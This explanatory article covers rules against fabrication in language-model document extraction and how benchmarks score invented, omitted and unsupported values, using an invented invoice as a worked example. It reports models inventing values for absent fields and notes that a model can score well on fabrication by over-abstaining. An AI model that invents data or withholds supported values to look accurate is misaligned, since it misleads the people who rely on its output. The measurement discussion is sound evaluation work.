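# Rules against fabrication in document extraction: whether AI models and agents follow them, and how unsupported content is measured

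## What does a rule against fabrication ask of a model?

Document extraction turns a document into named fields with values, such as the supplier, date and amount on an invoice, or the parties and end date of a contract. Many companies now use a large language model for this work, which is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes text in reply to instructions. Such a model can handle layouts that its developers never planned for. It can also write a value that the document does not contain, and nothing in the output distinguishes that value from the copied ones. Developers therefore usually add a rule that the model must supply only what the document contains. What the rule requires depends on its exact wording and on what the developer counts as being "in" the document.

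Suppose that Marlow Paper, an invented firm at 14 Canal Street, Birmingham, bills a customer on 3 November 2026. Invoice 4471 has two lines: 20 boxes of copier paper at £18.00 each (£360.00) and 4 toner cartridges at £55.00 each (£220.00). It has no grand total, no mention of tax, no country in the address and no purchase-order number, which is the reference a buyer issues with an order so that its accounts department can match the bill to it.

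The invoice is the source, meaning the document, record or tool output that the model has to work from. The developer also supplies a schema, which specifies the fields the output must have and the kinds of value each may take. In this example the fields are the supplier, invoice number, date, total, tax rate, country and purchase-order number. The purchase-order number is an absent field, meaning that it is in the schema but not in the source, so the correct answer is null, the explicit entry for "no value". The developer normally puts the rule against fabrication in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user input. Some developers run the model as an agent, which works in steps and calls tools. An invoice agent might open the attachment, extract the fields, look for the order in the purchasing system and enter the bill for payment.

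### How developers word the rule

*GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025), written for developers who use that OpenAI model, gives a complete prompt for extracting four fields from contracts: party name, jurisdiction, effective date and a summary of the termination clause. If a field is not in the source, the model should "set it to null rather than guessing". In the next line, the model is told to re-scan the source for missed fields before it returns anything. This matters because a model that returned null for every field would never break the rule against guessing but would be useless.

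The schema in that prompt allows null in three of its four fields, but the fourth, the party name, must be text. If a contract named no party, the model could not obey both the rule and the schema. Developers can easily create the same conflict by accident. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the documentation for a feature that makes a model's output follow a schema, requires developers to mark every field as required. They can allow null only by listing it as a second permitted type for the field.

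Developers tend to conflate three demands, two of which are to write null when a value is missing and to use only the source. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends telling the model to work from the provided documents and not from its general knowledge. The sample prompt for a "strictly grounded assistant" in Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* is much stricter, limiting the model to facts that the context directly mentions and forbidding common sense as well as outside knowledge. Limiting where values may come from does not by itself determine what the model should put in the empty purchase-order field, so the prompt also needs an instruction to leave it blank.

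However, a blank doesn't show why a value is missing. A null purchase-order number might mean that the invoice had none, that the scan was illegible or that the model overlooked a second page. So some developers also require an explicit statement that the value is missing. Nanonets' *Extract data*, product documentation for a document-processing agent, includes an instruction that fits the Marlow invoice: if there is no purchase-order number, "mark it as missing and ask the user". Anthropic has a version for free text. After drafting a press release, the model looks for a direct quotation to support each claim and replaces any claim that has none with empty square brackets, so a reader can see that something was removed.

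Saying that a value is missing from a document is different from saying that the thing does not exist. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that absence of evidence should not automatically become a factual "no". If the model writes "none" for the purchase-order number, it asserts that the buyer never issued one, when Marlow may simply have forgotten to print it. Writing zero for a missing tax rate is a similar mistake. One developer's system prompt, posted in the forum thread *Structured output generating meaningless data*, included an instruction to "leave all fields at their default values" when the model could extract nothing meaningful. That instruction is safe only if the defaults are blank, because a default of zero in the total would be a claim about the invoice.

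General requests for honesty are looser than the extraction rule. OpenAI (2025), in the Model Spec for its models' behavior, lists avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from mistakes. Singh and Okcular suggest a related instruction for ambiguous questions, which tells the model never to fabricate exact figures "when you are uncertain". That instruction depends on the model's uncertainty, and a model can be confidently wrong. The extraction rule depends instead on what the document contains, so the purchase-order field stays null if the document gives no number, however plausible a guess looks.

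Applying the rule to agents is more complicated, because developers often want them to keep working without stopping to ask. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, guidance for the company's current models, suggests a prompt that tells the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and to state them. This is sensible for a long task that would otherwise stall over a detail, but in invoice processing it is in tension with the null rule. If the agent finds the order in the purchasing system, the number has a source, though not the invoice. If the agent instead infers a likely number from last month's orders and mentions this in its closing message, it has disclosed the assumption, but the number is now in the accounts database, probably without that message.

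### What can happen to a single field

Each field on the Marlow invoice can end in one of five ways.

| Outcome | What the invoice contains | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | Invoice number 4471 | 4471 |
| Wrong value | Invoice number 4471 | 4417 |
| Omission | Invoice number 4471 | null |
| Correct null | No purchase-order number | null |
| Fabrication | No purchase-order number | PO-20931 |

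*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of extraction from PDF files, uses nearly the same categories. It separates omissions, accuracy errors and hallucinations, which it defines as output values that are absent from the source and which the table calls fabrication. It adds a category for structural errors, such as output that software cannot parse, and distinguishes a field that is explicitly null from one that the model left out. Other papers use "hallucination" for almost any unsupported or false output, so two studies that both report hallucination rates may be counting different things.

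Ferguson and colleagues gave their models a prompt with no rule against fabrication. They asked only for "all the required information" and for valid output. Their results therefore show what models do by default, but provide little evidence about whether models follow such a rule when given one.

Ferguson and colleagues write that hallucination may bring false information into the systems that use the output, while omission loses true information. In the buyer's accounts department, a null purchase-order number will usually stop the invoice and send it to a clerk, who writes to Marlow for the number. The invented PO-20931 may match no order, and then the clerk searches for one that never existed. Or it may happen to match another supplier's order, and the software pays the bill against the wrong budget without anyone checking. Omission usually does less harm, but if a model returns null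 for a renewal deadline that the contract does give, the deadline can pass unnoticed.

Neither failure is visible in the output alone, because an omitted value looks like a correct null and a fabricated value looks like a correct one. A person or a program has to check the output against the source. Researchers call declining to give a value abstention, and declining when the source contains the answer over-abstention. A model can score well on fabrication by over-abstaining often, so a low fabrication rate means little unless omissions are reported with it.

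### Faithful is not the same as true

The rule requires faithfulness, which means that an output agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model-written summaries with human labels, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage stating that water is odourless counts as a hallucination, even though the statement is true. Similarly, if Marlow had miscalculated the total for the copier paper and printed £350.00 instead of £360.00, the faithful extraction would be £350.00. A developer may well want a warning beside it, but a model that writes £360.00 without comment removes the evidence of the supplier's mistake.

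Models do not always follow the document in such conflicts. Google warns that Gemini 3 may revert to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional and have never existed. It recommends declaring the provided context the only source of truth for the session.

An output can be unfaithful by contradicting the source (an intrinsic hallucination) or by adding to it (an extrinsic hallucination). Bao and colleagues illustrate a contradiction with the source sentence "I ate the pizza" and the summary "I tossed away the pizza". For an addition, they give a source in which someone orders a pizza and a summary that calls the pizza yummy, which the source neither supports nor rules out. On the Marlow invoice, 4417 contradicts the printed number, while PO-20931 is an addition. A checker can catch the contradiction by finding one line of the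 invoice, but has to read the whole document to confirm that nothing supports the addition.

Some errors use only words from the source. In another example from Bao and colleagues, a passage gives the weight of goldfish as 1 pound and of koi as up to 2 pounds, but the summary gives the goldfish's weight for koi. A model makes the same kind of error when it copies 4471 into the purchase-order field. A program that only searched the invoice for "4471" would accept the value, but the value is still a fabrication because the invoice has no purchase-order number.

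### What counts as being in the source

The invoice has "3 November 2026" and the database requires 2026-11-03. Hardly any developer would object to the conversion, since the day is the same, but Google's strict prompt, which tells the model to report facts "exactly as they appear", would forbid it if a model took the prompt literally. If Marlow had printed 03/11/2026, converting the date would require deciding whether the day or the month comes first, which the invoice does not show. Instabase's *Prompting guidance*, documentation for another extraction product, advises developers with complex formatting needs to "extract first, then clean". Separating the steps also preserves the original string, so a person can check the conversion against it.

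How much variation is harmless also depends on the field being extracted. Ferguson and colleagues accept "ABC Corporation" for "ABC Corp" as a borrower's name, but require an exact match for an agreement's identifier.

The total is harder. Adding £360.00 and £220.00 gives £580.00, and both figures are on the invoice. Google warns that a blanket "do not infer" or "do not guess" can lead the model to fail at basic arithmetic, or at combining information from different parts of a document. It suggests instead telling the model to calculate and deduce from the provided text without using external information. The correct answer under that wording is £580.00, but the same guide also includes a strict prompt that forbids inference from the provided facts, which makes the correct answer null.

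Adding the two lines to get the total also assumes that there are no other charges. If Marlow still has to add tax or delivery, £580.00 is only a subtotal and is wrong as the amount due, even though the addition is right. Naming the field "sum of line items" instead of "total" would avoid the problem.

For the country field, Birmingham and the pound sign together point strongly to the United Kingdom, and most clerks would fill it in without a thought. But the inference depends on knowing that Birmingham is an English city whose businesses charge in pounds, which the page does not state, and there is also a Birmingham in Alabama. Google's milder wording does not clearly decide this case, because the answer is deduced from the text but also draws on outside knowledge.

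A tax rate of 20% goes further still. The model would be supplying the standard rate of British value added tax from general knowledge. The figure is correct for Britain but unsupported for Marlow's bill, because the invoice gives no sign that the rate applied to this sale, and a business too small to register for the tax charges none.

### Human readers disagree about the same cases

Bao and colleagues met these problems when they asked people to label summaries, and they gave up on a simple division into faithful and hallucinated. They used three labels for anything suspect:

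- **Questionable** covers wording that some readers would call a hallucination and others would not. One example turns "last August" into "the August of last year". Another rounds a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to almost 3 hours.
- **Benign** covers clear additions that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader finds them acceptable or welcome. A source mentions President Biden and the summary calls him Joe Biden, or a source gives the price of Tesla's Model S and the summary adds that Tesla makes it.
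- **Unwanted** covers the rest: contradictions, and additions that are neither supported nor inferable nor factual.

The computed total and the inferred country would probably count as benign under these definitions. That judgement suits a summary, where a person reads the addition in context, but it works badly for a payment system, which can't assess whether a guess is helpful.

Even the published examples seem inconsistent. One source describes Albert Brooks and the director and writers of *Finding Dory* without calling it a film. The summary calls it a film, and this addition is labeled benign. Another source reports 77,984 confirmed cases as of 22 February 2020, in every province of China and more than two dozen other countries. The summary calls them cases of "the disease", and this addition is labeled unwanted because the source does not specify a disease and a reader cannot infer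 one with certainty. But the addition is true, and most readers would infer it as readily as they would infer that *Finding Dory* is a film. Since the definition requires an unwanted addition to be non-factual, benign looks like the better label.

Most of the 11 annotators were experts in detecting hallucinations, and at least two labelled each batch, but they still disagreed about some summaries. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.748 for summaries at the two extremes, consistent and unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when the researchers counted benign cases as consistent, and to 0.58 when they also treated questionable as a separate class. The annotators first worked alone and then discussed their differences. Before the discussion, agreement could be as low as 0.

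The choice of definition also changes how models compare. The benchmark covers ten models from 2024 or earlier and 66 source passages, though the published percentages fit 61 summaries per model. Bao and colleagues chose passages on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the rates are far from typical of ordinary summaries. GPT-4o had unwanted content in 39.34% of its summaries. Counting questionable cases as well raised the figure to 52.46%, and also counting benign ones raised it to 65.57%. With both categories counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 49.18% to 83.61% and it dropped from fourth place to joint seventh, because in 21.31% of its summaries the worst thing the annotators found was a benign addition.

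## How is an invented value scored in document extraction?

Evaluators usually compare the model's output with an answer key. Someone reads each document in advance and writes down the correct entry for every field in the schema, including null where the document gives nothing. Software then compares each field of the output with the key. The key for the Marlow invoice would have 4471 as the invoice number and null as the purchase-order number, so the software would count PO-20931 as an invention. The author of the key also has to settle doubtful cases, such as whether the total should be null or £580.00. That decision determines whether a model that returns £580.00 is counted as fabricating the total or one that returns null is counted as omitting it.

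Even with a perfect key, the result depends on which fields the developer counts and what the developer divides by.

### Three rates from one output

Suppose a system fills in 1,000 fields. The documents state a value for 900 of them and nothing for the other 100.

| Fields | Right value | Wrong value | Null | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 with a value in the source | 880 | 20 | 0 | n/a |
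| 100 absent from the source | n/a | n/a | 70 | 30 |

The developer could report any of these figures:

- The system's accuracy is 95%, because 880 right values and 70 correct nulls make 950 correct fields out of 1,000.
- Its fabrication rate on absent fields is 30%, because it invented a value for 30 of the 100.
- Of the values it returned, 3.2% are invented. It returned 930 values (880 right, 20 wrong and 30 invented), and 30 divided by 930 is 3.2%.

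All of these are correct, but a buyer who saw only the accuracy could not tell that the system fills almost a third of the blanks. With 900 values present and 100 absent, 95% accuracy is compatible with any fabrication rate from 0% to 50%. A system would score 95% if it returned all 100 nulls correctly but missed 50 of the 900 values, or if it got all 900 values right but invented 50 of the absent ones.

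The 3.2% is misleading in a different way, because it depends on how many fields are absent. If 500 of the 1,000 fields were absent and the system behaved as before, it would invent 150 values and return 500 others, so 23% of the returned values would be invented. The fabrication rate on absent fields would still be 30%. That rate is therefore better for comparing models across different collections of documents, while an accounts department can use the share of returned values to see how much of its own database is made up.

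Many papers report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the system found. If only values count as answers, the example system has a precision of 880 out of 930 (94.6%) and a recall of 880 out of 900 (97.8%). The F1 score, which combines the two, is 96.2%. The 70 correct nulls don't affect any of these scores.

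A developer can also calculate precision and recall for the nulls themselves. The system returned 70 of the 100 nulls it should have, so its null recall is 70% and its fabrication rate is the remaining 30%. All 70 nulls were correct, so its null precision is 100%. The more cautious system, which blanked 50 values that the documents did contain, would have a null recall of 100% but a null precision of only 67% (100 correct nulls out of 150). Both systems are 95% accurate, but their null scores differ widely, and the second system's lower null precision shows that it abstains too often.

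A published "hallucination rate" may not match any of these measures. In *EviBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand products when evidence is missing or conflicting, the rate covers answering when the model should abstain, citing an unavailable source and giving a wrong value. Scored this way field by field, the example system would have a rate of 5%, because its 20 wrong values would be counted along with its 30 invented ones. The calculation also excludes every output that does not fit the schema, so a model that often produces broken output has fewer outputs in which a hallucination can be counted. The paper recommends reading the rate alongside the share of outputs that fit the schema.

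### The February ExtractBench

Two unrelated research teams each published a benchmark called ExtractBench in 2026. Ferguson and colleagues at Contextual AI released the first in February. It has 35 PDFs totaling 2,076 pages and five schemas, for sports results, credit agreements, research papers, résumés and the financial reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The answer key has 12,867 fields, counting every item in every list. Human annotators spent 67.9 hours on the answer key, including 56.1 hours on seven financial reports, whose schema has 369 fields.

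To tell omissions from hallucinations, the scoring software marks each field as present, null or missing (left out of the output). Separating null from missing is useful because an explicit null is an answer, while a missing field may only mean that the model reached its output limit before getting to it.

The published results don't use these distinctions. Ferguson and colleagues report how often models produced valid output and how many fields passed, but they give no separate fabrication rate, and readers can't calculate one from their tables. They tested six models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) on all 35 documents, and only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid output. The pass rate counts a whole list as one field, which gives 3,086 fields per model. Across all six models, 844 of 18,516 fields passed, or 4.6%. Gemini 3 Flash had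 the highest pass rate, at 6.9%.

No model produced valid output for any of the seven financial reports, but this 0% is almost no evidence of how often the models invented values. Of the 42 attempts, 19 ended in an empty response, which cannot contain an invented value. Another 20 failed because of a trailing comma before a closing bracket, which strict software refuses to read. Those outputs would have scored zero whether they contained hundreds of correct values or hundreds of invented ones.

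Those seven reports also account for 84% of the fields counted in the pass rate, so they lower the total. Without them, 28.0% of fields passed. When Ferguson and colleagues looked only at valid outputs, 72.9% of fields passed, although valid outputs came mostly from the easier documents. Lists lowered the scores too. On the sports results, 27 of 30 outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed, because a list of athletes could fail as a whole even when most of its values were right.

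Ferguson and colleagues then repeated the experiment using the providers' own features for forcing output to fit a schema. The number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77, partly because all three providers rejected the résumé schema.

### The July ExtractBench

In July 2026 Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues at LlamaIndex, a document-software company, published a larger benchmark under the same name. It tests 14 systems on 370 documents of 67 types, with 4,869 pages in total. The systems are single calls to a model, coding agents that can write and run programs to read a document, and commercial extraction services.

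This benchmark treats a missing field as a null. Every single-value field counts towards both precision and recall, with these results:

| Answer key | Model's output | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Same value | Credit in both precision and recall |
| Value | Different value | Miss in both |
| Value | Null, or field left out | Miss in both |
| Null | Null, or field left out | Credit in both |
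| Null | Value | Miss in both |

A model therefore gains credit for a correct null and loses credit for an invented value, but it loses the same amount for an omission or a mistyped digit. In the 1,000-field example, 950 fields would be correct, so precision, recall and F1 would all be 95%. For single-value fields, this F1 equals accuracy and, like accuracy, does not show the 30% fabrication rate.

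Precision and recall differ only for lists of records, where a missing row lowers recall and an extra row lowers precision. On documents longer than 50 pages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had 83.7% precision and 26.5% recall, meaning that most of what it returned was right but it left out most of the rows.

Because the benchmark treats a missing field as a null, a model that stops halfway through a form still earns credit for every blank field in the half it never reached. The benchmark's schemas for Form 1040, the US income tax return, have between 1,343 and 1,368 fields, and many belong to optional schedules that a particular taxpayer did not file. Correct nulls could make up a large part of the score on these forms, but the published tables don't show how large.

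LlamaIndex's own product, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, came first with an average F1 of 95.6%. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 93.6%, and the weakest system, NuExtract3, scored 47.9%. LlamaIndex has an obvious interest in the result of its own test, though it has released the data and the scoring code.

The averages also mix accuracy with reliability, because a document that a system fails to return scores zero. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 87.1% with Opus 4.8, but it returned only 336 of the 370 documents. Its average over those 336 is about 96%. That figure overstates its accuracy, since most of its failures came from limits on size or schema and the missing documents were probably harder than average. But most of the gap between Claude Code and the leader comes from documents with no output, which contain no invented values.

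Long schemas were also much less of a problem than in February. Codex returned all 35 documents whose schemas had more than 150 fields, and scored 90.3% on them.

Unlike the February prompt, the July prompt included a rule for absent fields: "Use null for fields not present in the document." Both coding agents and the single-call models that used the standard prompt received this rule. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues did not run the same models without it, so the scores cannot show whether the rule made a difference.

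They say the characteristic failure on dense forms is invention, where a model fills in a field that the form leaves blank. Overall scores on dense documents ranged from 54.4% to 95.5%. Those scores also reflect missed checkboxes, mislabelled fields and documents that a system never returned, so a fabrication rate can't be calculated from them.

| | February ExtractBench | July ExtractBench |
|---|---|---|
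| Source | Ferguson and colleagues, Contextual AI | Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, LlamaIndex |
| Documents | 35 | 370 |
| Systems tested | 6 models | 14 models, agents and services |
| Field left out of the output | Separate from null | Same as null |
| Null rule in the prompt | No | Yes, for systems using the standard prompt |
| Best overall result | 6.9% of fields passed | 95.6% average F1 |
| Separate fabrication rate | None | None |

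The bottom rows show why readers have to keep the two apart. The documents, the systems and the method of counting all changed in the five months between the ExtractBench scores of 6.9% and 95.6%, so the difference doesn't measure how much extraction improved.

*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the LlamaIndex team, reports that by November many systems were scoring above 95% on older benchmarks. Its harder test has 100 synthetic documents and 144,141 expected values, including nulls. Besides F1, it reports how many documents a system extracts without a single error. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, extracted 61 of the 100 without error, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra extracted 59. This measure is useful to a company that wants to process documents without human review, but it doesn't distinguish an invented value from a wrong digit, since either one fails the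 document.

Accuracy can be much higher when scored by field than by whole document. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, tested GPT-5 on finding personal information in short texts, with 56 possible categories such as names and credit card details. GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right, but only 46% of its outputs were entirely correct. Most of the 56 categories will be absent from any one text, so many of the correct fields are probably blanks.

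### When the answer key is wrong

Goh and Mueller built that dataset because they did not trust the existing ones. They work for Cleanlab, which sells software for detecting errors in data, and they had noticed that many apparent model errors were really mistakes in the answer key. They ran several public datasets through Cleanlab's software. In FIRE, a set of financial texts, annotators had extracted an item from one text and ignored an equivalent item in another. A set of lease contracts had similar inconsistencies, and many labels in a set of personal information were plainly wrong.

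Cleanlab's article does not say what percentage of labels were wrong, and the company benefits if readers think that datasets need cleaning. To produce a usable version of FIRE, Cleanlab removed five ambiguous or overlapping fields, including "Action" and "Sector", and merged two place fields into one. Some of the problems with the labels therefore came from fields that nobody could have filled in consistently.

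Errors in the key distort a fabrication rate more than they distort accuracy. Suppose that in the 1,000-field example, annotators had overlooked ten values that the documents did contain, and the system had found all ten. The key has null for these fields, so the scorer counts the ten correct values among the 30 inventions. With a corrected key, the system has 20 inventions in 90 absent fields, and its fabrication rate falls from 30% to 22%. Its accuracy rises by only one point, to 96%, because accuracy is calculated over all 1,000 fields and the fabrication rate only over the absent ones.

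Both benchmarks named ExtractBench may have errors in their answer keys. Ferguson and colleagues used three annotators and reviewed their work, but did not report how often the annotators agreed. For most of its ordinary business documents, the July team ran several extraction systems and, where all of them gave the same answer, including null, used that answer as the candidate entry in the key. Two coding agents tried to settle the disagreements, and people checked those the agents could not settle. This saves a lot of labour, but if every system misses the same value, the key may contain null, and a better system that later finds the value will lose marks. This error is less likely in the 169 scanned forms because a person checked every field.

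### Searching for a quotation

A company that receives a new invoice has no answer key to check the extracted values against. It can instead require the model to return a verbatim quotation with each value, then search for that quotation in the source. If the search fails, the software replaces the value with null.

Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) used a search of this kind in *SEER* to measure hallucination. They asked 14 open models to copy out the phrases in a text that express emotion. Their software then looked for an exact match for each phrase in the text, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The hallucination rate is the share of returned phrases with no match. On single sentences, three small models had the highest rates: Phi-4-mini (16.3%), LLaMA 3.1 8B (15.2%) and LLaMA 3.2 3B (12.3%).

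The search has to allow harmless differences without accepting everything. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a stricter version, which ignores differences in spacing and quotation mark style but requires one unbroken passage of at least two words and eight characters. The minimum length guards against very short strings that match by chance. A model could not justify a value on the Marlow invoice by quoting only "4471". It would have to quote something like "Invoice 4471", which also shows what the number is.

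A phrase can appear in the text and still be the wrong one to extract. In Sampath and colleagues' longer passages, models marked emotional phrases in up to 50% of the neutral sentences. The hallucination rate does not include these errors when the phrase is copied exactly, because the search finds it in the text.

Extraction tools can also copy text from elsewhere on the page into a field that is blank in the document. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues show a medical payment statement on which each claim has a status, such as "APPROVES" or "DENIES", but the status field for the individual service is blank. The extraction service Datalab filled the blank field with the claim's status. Searching the page for the extracted value would not catch this error, because the value does appear there.

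*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) reports an error that passed a slightly better check, which confirmed that the quotation existed and that the numbers and units in the value matched those in the quotation. The model Qwen-plus gave 65 g as the threshold for aborting a test. The quoted sentence contained 65 g, so the value passed, and only a further rule that looked for wording about an abort removed it. Overall, the quotation checks turned plausible errors into nulls, which later software can detect, but they also removed some correct values.

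*BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026), which describes a system that collects data on how batteries age, explicitly requires that each value come with a quotation that occurs in the named source, and that the value follow from that quotation. If the model can't meet both conditions, it has to answer "not stated". The prompt also forbids the model from inferring a battery's chemistry from the name of its dataset, even if an expert could.

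| Entry for the Marlow invoice | Quotation offered | Does it occur? | Does it support the entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order PO-20931 | "Purchase order PO-20931" | No | No |
| Purchase order 4471 | "Invoice 4471" | Yes | No |
| Country: United Kingdom | "14 Canal Street, Birmingham" | Yes | Only with outside knowledge |
| Total: £580.00 | "£360.00" and "£220.00" | Yes | Only after adding them |
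| Invoice number: null | None | Nothing to search for | Nothing to check |

BatteryLake automatically searches the source for the quotation, which is easy to do. Checking whether the quotation supports the value is harder to automate, and BatteryLake relies for this on the model following its prompt and on human reviewers, who see the value and the quotation side by side. Zhu and colleagues write that the search makes most hallucinations detectable, but they give no error rates for the extraction, so the claim remains untested.

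Another option is to have a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, check the second condition. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) uses one for medical claims. The judge receives the question, the claim and the quotation, and must treat the quotation as the only evidence. If it cannot decide between two verdicts, it must choose the less favourable one. A judge can catch the invoice number in the purchase-order field, but the company then depends on a second model that can also make mistakes.

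Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, applied a quotation search to descriptions of about 410,000 plants and animals. Of 10.8 million possible entries, the model left 37.47% blank, and the software rejected another 9.46% because it could not find the quotation in the description. A correct value with a slightly reworded quotation would also be rejected, so the 9.46% is not a fabrication rate. A later search found only 90.12% of the stored quotations word for word in the source, although the filter should have rejected the rest.

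Wang also sampled 100 entries, excluding safety-critical traits such as toxicity, and judged that the quotation supported the value in every one, though Wang was the only rater. The descriptions came from another language model, so even a perfect quotation shows only that the value agrees with machine-written text. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when source pages contain errors.

A system can also point to a place on the page instead of quoting from it. The July ExtractBench tests this on documents with verified locations. A value counts only if it is correct and the system draws a box around the right words. The overlap between that box and the true one must be at least half of the total area the two cover. The best system, again LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, scored 46.4%. When it only had to name the right page, it scored 84.9%. A reviewer would usually land on the right page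 but often have to search that page for the value.

Quotations and boxes don't help detect omissions, because a system that returns null has nothing to quote or point to. It could pass every quotation check by returning null for every field on an invoice. A company that relies on these checks still needs an answer key for a sample of its documents, if only to find out how many values the system leaves out.

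### Token probability as a warning sign

Some developers hope to identify doubtful values from the model's confidence. BatteryLake gives each value a confidence score between 0 and 1, accepts values above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. If the system accepted 80% of values automatically and 2% of those were wrong, 1.6% of all values would be undetected errors, assuming the reviewers made no mistakes. Raising the threshold should reduce these errors and increase the reviewers' work, but it works only if wrong values tend to have lower scores than right ones.

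Token probability is one possible source for such a score. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers, and it assigns a probability to each token it might write next. In *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025) tested whether low probabilities indicate bad extractions. They asked models to extract disability percentages and compensation amounts from Argentine court rulings on traffic accidents.

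Vargas and colleagues used software to select the passages of a ruling that seemed relevant, but it sometimes picked passages that did not contain the figure. The correct answer was then an empty one, but the smallest model, LLaMA-2 7B, tended to supply a figure anyway. The researchers collected such passages into a separate test. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) improved LLaMA-2 7B's result on that test by 47.78 percentage points. The larger LLaMA-2 70B, which had invented much less before fine-tuning, improved by 7.78 points.

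For the warning sign, they used the lowest token probability in each answer, reasoning that one doubtful digit makes a whole amount doubtful. An answer would count as a possible hallucination if that probability fell below a threshold. They found no threshold that separated right extractions from wrong ones. Some correct answers had very low probabilities, and some wrong answers had high ones.

A token's probability is the model's estimate of how likely it is to come next given the preceding text, so a value can get a high probability even if the document does not contain it. A model asked for the tax rate on a British invoice may give 20% a high probability simply because so many British invoices have that rate. The Marlow invoice has no tax rate, but that may do little to lower the probability.

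The test was small, with 120 samples from 30 rulings, and the models are now old. It also covered only one way of turning token probabilities into a score. Vargas and colleagues conclude that the method is insufficient on its own, which leaves open whether it could help in combination with others. In BatteryLake, Zhu and colleagues set the confidence threshold for the most important fields, a battery's chemistry and nominal capacity, so high that a person almost always checks the value.

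## How is unsupported content detected in summaries and answers?

Two good summaries of the same document may not share a single sentence, so software can't compare a summary with an answer key as it can an invoice field, which has one right entry. Evaluators therefore usually split the text into claims, check whether the source supports each one, and combine the verdicts into a score. Their choices at each step can change the published rate of unsupported content more than switching models does.

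### Splitting the text into claims

Suppose a model summarises the Marlow invoice for a manager: "Marlow Paper billed us on 3 November 2026 for 20 boxes of copier paper and 4 toner cartridges, with payment due in 30 days." The invoice gives no payment terms. A language model splits the sentence into claims, and a checker compares each one with the invoice.

| Claim | What the invoice contains | Verdict |
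|---|---|---|
| Marlow Paper sent the bill | Marlow's name and address | Supported |
| The bill's date is 3 November 2026 | The same date | Supported |
| The bill covers 20 boxes of copier paper | A line for 20 boxes | Supported |
| The bill covers 4 toner cartridges | A line for 4 cartridges | Supported |
| Payment is due in 30 days | Nothing about payment terms | Unsupported |

The comparison tests whether the source entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true whenever the source is. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of hallucination detection, distinguishes claims that the evidence supports, contradicts or leaves undetermined. The invoice leaves the 30 days undetermined, but faithfulness scoring normally counts that as a failure, just like a contradiction.

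*HalluScan* (2026) defines that score as the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. The summary above gets 4 out of 5, or 80%. If the splitter had put the paper and the toner into one claim, the same sentence would get 3 out of 4, or 75%. Belikova and Rykov conclude that results from different ways of splitting are not interchangeable, even when the checking is similar.

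Models that split a response into separate claims seldom misstate it. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. They found one factual error and 13 claims that made no sense on their own, as would happen if a claim mentioned "it" without saying what "it" was.

Unsupported details are harder to notice when a checker assesses several claims as one. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the checker tended to pass a multi-part claim when it had evidence for only part of it. For example, if "billed on 3 November 2026, with payment due in 30 days" remained a single claim, a checker might find the date in the source and approve the whole claim, even if the source didn't mention the payment term.

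Splitting a summary into smaller claims doesn't always make checking more accurate. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved results when each part had its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. With coarse evidence or unreliable verdicts, splitting made no difference or made results worse. One reason is that more claims mean more chances for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one claim in 18% of perfectly faithful 20-claim summaries.

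### One error, two rates

If ten summaries have 20 claims each, and one claim in each summary is unsupported, then 5% of the claims are unsupported and 100% of the summaries contain an unsupported claim. If all ten unsupported claims were in one summary, the rate per claim would still be 5%, but the rate per summary would be 10%.

Someone who acts on a whole summary usually cares more about the rate per summary. The rate per claim is also easy to lower without removing any invented content. If one of a summary's 20 claims is invented, adding 20 trivial but true claims halves the rate from 5% to 2.5%. But the rate per summary doesn't distinguish a summary with one wrong date from one that is mostly invented, and it tends to penalise long summaries.

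Under the usual strict rule, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether human labellers apply that rule. Five open models judged every sentence in four collections of summaries where people had given each summary only one label. If people applied the strict rule, their labels should follow the worst sentence in each summary. The labels followed the average sentence more closely for all five judges in two of the collections, and for three of the five in the other two. On the largest collection, the biggest judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the human labels when averaged and 0.39 under the strict rule.

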